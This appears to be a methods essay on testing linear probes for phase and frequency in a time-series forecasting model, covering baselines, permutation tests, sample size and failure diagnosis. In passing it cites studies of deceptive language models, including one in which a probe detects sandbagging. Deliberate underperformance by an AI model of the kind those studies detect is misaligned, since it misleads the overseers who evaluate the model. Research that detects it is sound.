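The original study split its data by window, so its test set held new phases of frequencies that were also in the training set. With phase as the target, a probe could score well on that split even if the network had no code for phase that was shared across frequencies. Suppose each frequency's phases form a circle in its own randomly oriented plane. To read sin φ, the probe must respond fully to one direction in each plane and not at all to the perpendicular one. That is two conditions per frequency, or 498 for 249 frequencies. The probe has 256 weights, enough to satisfy about half of them, so its R² on new phases would be about 256/498, or 0.51. On frequencies absent from training, its R² would be 0 or lower.

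The phase study divides the frequencies into five equal groups and tests on each group in turn after training on the other four. Its control task shifts the labels at each frequency by a random angle, using the same angle for all windows at that frequency. A probe can predict these labels only by learning each frequency separately. Running the control under both splits would show how much of a score such learning can produce.

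### Baselines and the dead salmon

A linear probe on the raw samples can barely distinguish low frequencies from high ones, but with the right weights it can recover phase exactly, because the first sample equals sin φ at every frequency and a fixed weighted sum of all 512 samples gives cos φ. A perfect score on the network's activations would therefore mean that the network had made frequency readable, but for phase it might only mean that the network had preserved what was already readable in the input.

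The fixed weights are a better reference than a fitted baseline, which could hide this. Sine waves with different whole-number frequencies are orthogonal over the window, so a ridge probe trained on some of them learns nothing about the others. On the raw samples, it would score about 1 with a split by window and about 0 with a split by frequency.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers an argument and a test for the random-weights baseline. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability research has this problem and a deeper one, which is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same activations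 equally well. The more explanations a researcher considers, the more likely it therefore is that a spurious one fits.

Its first remedy is to run the whole analysis on networks that cannot contain the finding. If the researcher tests B randomised networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. That is low enough for a single test, but a Bonferroni correction for five probe sites requires 0.01. The phase study therefore uses 100 networks, which lowers the minimum to 0.0099.

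The paper also suggests other ways to randomise, including random rotations of the activations. Rotations cannot work for a ridge probe, because its score is exactly the same after a rotation. Every randomised network would tie with the trained one, so p would always be 1.

Beyond the test, the paper asks researchers to report their uncertainty and to say whether other explanations fit equally well. To the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics, it replies that many of the better methods, such as probes of limited capacity, are already statistical remedies. That seems right, but an interpretation can pass such a test and still fail a further one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia language models. It matched each feature to the next word most over-represented where the feature was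 active. The matching test rejected all 16 fake features. But when the study removed real features that had passed, only 45% of the removals had the expected effect of harming the prediction of the feature's own word more than that of other words. The figure for matched controls was 0.5%, so passing was still informative.

A tie between trained and random networks also does not prove that the information is absent. Much of the information about part of speech is already in the word embeddings, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that a target not linearly readable from the input would make a useful contrast. Frequency is such a target. Phase is linearly readable from the input, so if trained and random networks tie on it with high scores, both have probably preserved it.

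### Sample size and a criterion set in advance

With 100 phases at each of 249 frequencies, the study has 24,900 windows, but they are not independent tests. If the probe misreads one window at 101 Hz, it will probably misread others at 101 Hz. With m windows per frequency and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective sample size is the total number of windows divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ρ = 0.2, that is about 1,200. Ten times as many phases would raise it only to about 1,240, so getting much more precision requires more frequencies.

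Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole frequencies. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which studies language models, similarly resamples whole scenarios because several test items share each one. If neighbouring frequencies tend to fail together, resampling blocks of neighbours is safer. The probes should also be refitted on each resample, with all copies of a frequency in the same fold, because resampling only the test results ignores variation from training.

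Success criteria should test separately whether an effect exists and how large it is. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which studies whether expressions of certainty survive when a language model condenses its memory, registered criteria for both before its replication. The effect would count as not replicated if a sign test gave p ≥ 0.05. The prediction of its size would count as failed if the average effect fell outside 8 to 25 percentage points, whatever the sign test showed.

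For the phase study, a reasonable rule would be:

- Phase is linearly recoverable if the 95% interval for R² on new frequencies lies entirely above 0.5, and the attempt has failed if the interval lies entirely below 0.5.
- If the interval includes 0.5, the result is inconclusive and the study needs more frequencies.
- Training made phase more readable if the trained network beats the random ones at p ≤ 0.01 for at least one site.

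The value of 0.5 is a judgement, and another researcher might choose 0.8. Basing the rule on an interval avoids the problem with the deception replication, which missed its threshold of 0.94 by much less than its standard error.

Researchers should also decide the analysis in advance, including the penalty, the layers and the rule for choosing among them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested how often findings about circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task) change between defensible analyses. It reports a flip rate of 0.73, and standardising the most influential choice, the metric, would remove only 0.14 of that.

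### Comparing the two effects

An R² of 0.6 for frequency and 0.5 for phase does not show that the network represents frequency better. The signal may reveal less about phase, or an untrained network may already do better on one target than on the other. Both problems have the same solution, which is to measure the probe's gain over the baseline as a share of the gain that was possible:

share = (S − B) / (C − B)

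S is the probe's score, B is the baseline, and C is the ceiling, the best score possible from the input. Yang and colleagues use this form for accuracy, with chance as the baseline.

Without noise, the ceiling is 1 for both targets. Suppose that a follow-up adds noise, which lowers the ceiling more for phase than for frequency, and uses the average of the untrained networks as the baseline:

| Target | Score | Baseline | Ceiling | Share | Standard error | 95% interval |
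|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| Phase | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.02 to 0.52 |

The effect for frequency is statistically significant and the effect for phase is not, but concluding that training helps with frequency and not with phase requires a test of the difference between the two effects. That difference is 0.15. If the two estimates were independent, its standard error would be √(0.12² + 0.14²), or 0.18, and the interval would run from −0.21 to 0.51. The data are compatible with a large advantage for frequency, no difference, or an advantage for phase.

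The estimates are not independent, because both probes use the same windows. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is √(0.12² + 0.14² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.14), or 0.13, and the interval narrows to between −0.11 and 0.41. In practice, resampling the frequencies and recomputing both shares and their difference each time accounts for the correlation without a separate estimate of it.

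These figures also don't show that the two effects are equal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* accepts two conditions as equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for their difference lies within a preset margin of ±0.05. A standard error of 0.13 is too large to meet that standard, even with a wider margin of ±0.1. With that standard error, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least 0.37, or 2.8 standard errors. A pilot study can show whether the standard error is likely to be too large before the main experiment.

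Four times as many frequencies would halve the standard error, and the same estimate would then have an interval from 0.02 to 0.28. But the range contains only 249 whole-number frequencies, so the researcher would have to add fractional ones. At 10.5 Hz, the phase at the start of the window and the phase at the start of the forecast differ by half a turn, so the researcher would also have to choose between the two phases.

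The share becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. If untrained networks reach 0.97 and the ceiling is 1, an error of 0.01 in the probe's score changes the share by 0.33. This could well happen for phase, since a linear probe can already read it from the raw input. In that case, the plain scores are more informative, and the right conclusion is that training had almost no room to improve the score.

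### Finding the cause of a failure

If the phase probe fails, the explanations that are most basic and easiest to test should come first, because each later check depends on the earlier ones having passed.

| Possible cause | Check that settles it | Consequence for the original claims |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pipeline | Rerun the frequency probe in its original form | None until the pipeline works |
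| The signal does not determine phase | Calculate phase from the raw signal | None, since no network could succeed |
| Preprocessing removes phase | Calculate phase from the standardised input | The broad claim covers only what reaches the first layer |
| Wrong coding | Fit the probe to a simulated perfect code, then fit one probe per frequency | None if a better label works on new data |
| Wrong layer | Probe every site, including the encoder | Phase is readable elsewhere than frequency |
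| Pooling or probe | Read single positions, and try a nonlinear probe with the control task | A nonlinear success supports a claim about information, not about linear recovery |
| Too little data | Plot the score against the number of training frequencies | None while the score is still rising |
| Not in the representation | All of the above, plus a planted signal | The broad claim fails for this model |

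If the frequency probe fails too, the researcher can look for the cause by adding a small multiple of sin φ to the recorded activations along a random direction and checking whether a probe finds it. If the probe misses it, the fitting or scoring code is broken. Otherwise, the remaining possible causes are the signals and the code that extracts the activations. If those match the original and the frequency probe still fails, the direct replication has failed, which counts against the original study much more than any result about phase. The frequency probe could also pass the original test but fail on new frequencies, which would mean the original probe had learned its frequencies one by one.

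Noiseless waves between 2 and 250 Hz determine phase exactly, but this might not hold for another target or frequency range. At 256 Hz, the samples alternate between sin φ and −sin φ, so phases of 30 and 150 degrees produce the same signal. Similarly, the calculation on the standardised input succeeds for phase but would fail for amplitude, whatever the network had learned.

Fitting one probe per frequency is the most useful check on the coding. If the separate probes succeed and the joint one fails, the network encodes phase in a way that depends on frequency. The label may refer to the wrong moment, as in the example with odd and even frequencies. Relabelling would then solve the problem, as it did for Othello. If no relabelling works, the network has the information but no common direction for phase, so phase is linearly recoverable within each frequency but not across them.

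Pooling is unlikely to explain a failure at the original probe sites, because the decoder has a single state per window and nothing needs averaging. Aionoscope does average over time, so its typical score of 0.023 for phase is a poor prediction of this study's result. The encoder, however, has a separate vector for each patch, and averaging them could remove phase.

Even after all these checks, a low score shows that the target is absent only if the measurement could have detected it at that site. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in a measurement of how much of a direction lies within a set of directions related to moral judgement. At one position in the language model OLMo-3, directions known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the top 5% of random directions scored above 0.557.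 A low score at that position was therefore not evidence that a direction was unrelated to moral judgement. The activations there varied in only about 15 effective dimensions, so random directions could differ little from moral ones. For the same reason, the planted phase signal has to go into the layer where the probe failed. Weakening the signal until the probe misses it also shows how weak a phase code the study could have overlooked.

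When a study applies an old probe unchanged, the order of checks changes and refitting comes first. When Yoo and Skapars trained a new probe on sandbagging instead of reusing the roleplaying probe, AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.869, so the activations did contain information about sandbagging.

### What each outcome means for the original claims

If phase is recoverable and the trained network beats the random ones, the result supports the broad claim, because the study could have gone the other way. If phase is recoverable but random networks do as well, the activations still carry phase, but that can't be attributed to training. The frequency result would then be more interesting, provided the trained network beats random ones on frequency.

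If phase fails every check, the broad claim is wrong for linear codes at these sites in this model. That failure wouldn't affect the narrow claim about frequency, which implied nothing about phase. It would undermine only Pagani and colleagues' suggestion that their result extends to other signal properties.

A partial failure is also plausible and would narrow the broad claim without refuting it. The model forecasts waves accurately only up to about 25 Hz. If a forecast also starts at the right point in the cycle, which the frequency study did not measure, its first value is proportional to sin φ. A probe on the output layer should then recover sin φ easily at low frequencies, even if it fails above 130 Hz, where forecasts collapse. Reporting R² separately for the two ranges would test this. If the prediction holds, the claim should cover only the waves that the model can forecast.

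Even a successful replication may hold only for the model tested. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an effect that was preregistered, well powered and controlled for confounds, but disappeared when the researchers used another trained copy of the same model. Amazon has released four sizes of Chronos-Bolt, so repeating the phase probe on the other three would be an easy first test of whether the result holds across the family or only for the smallest model.

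The report should also identify which part of the original finding carried over. For example, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which repeats a well-known experiment on how language models plan rhymes, reports that it reproduced the shape of the published curve on open models but not the mechanism behind it. For phase, a successful probe would reproduce only the finding about readability.
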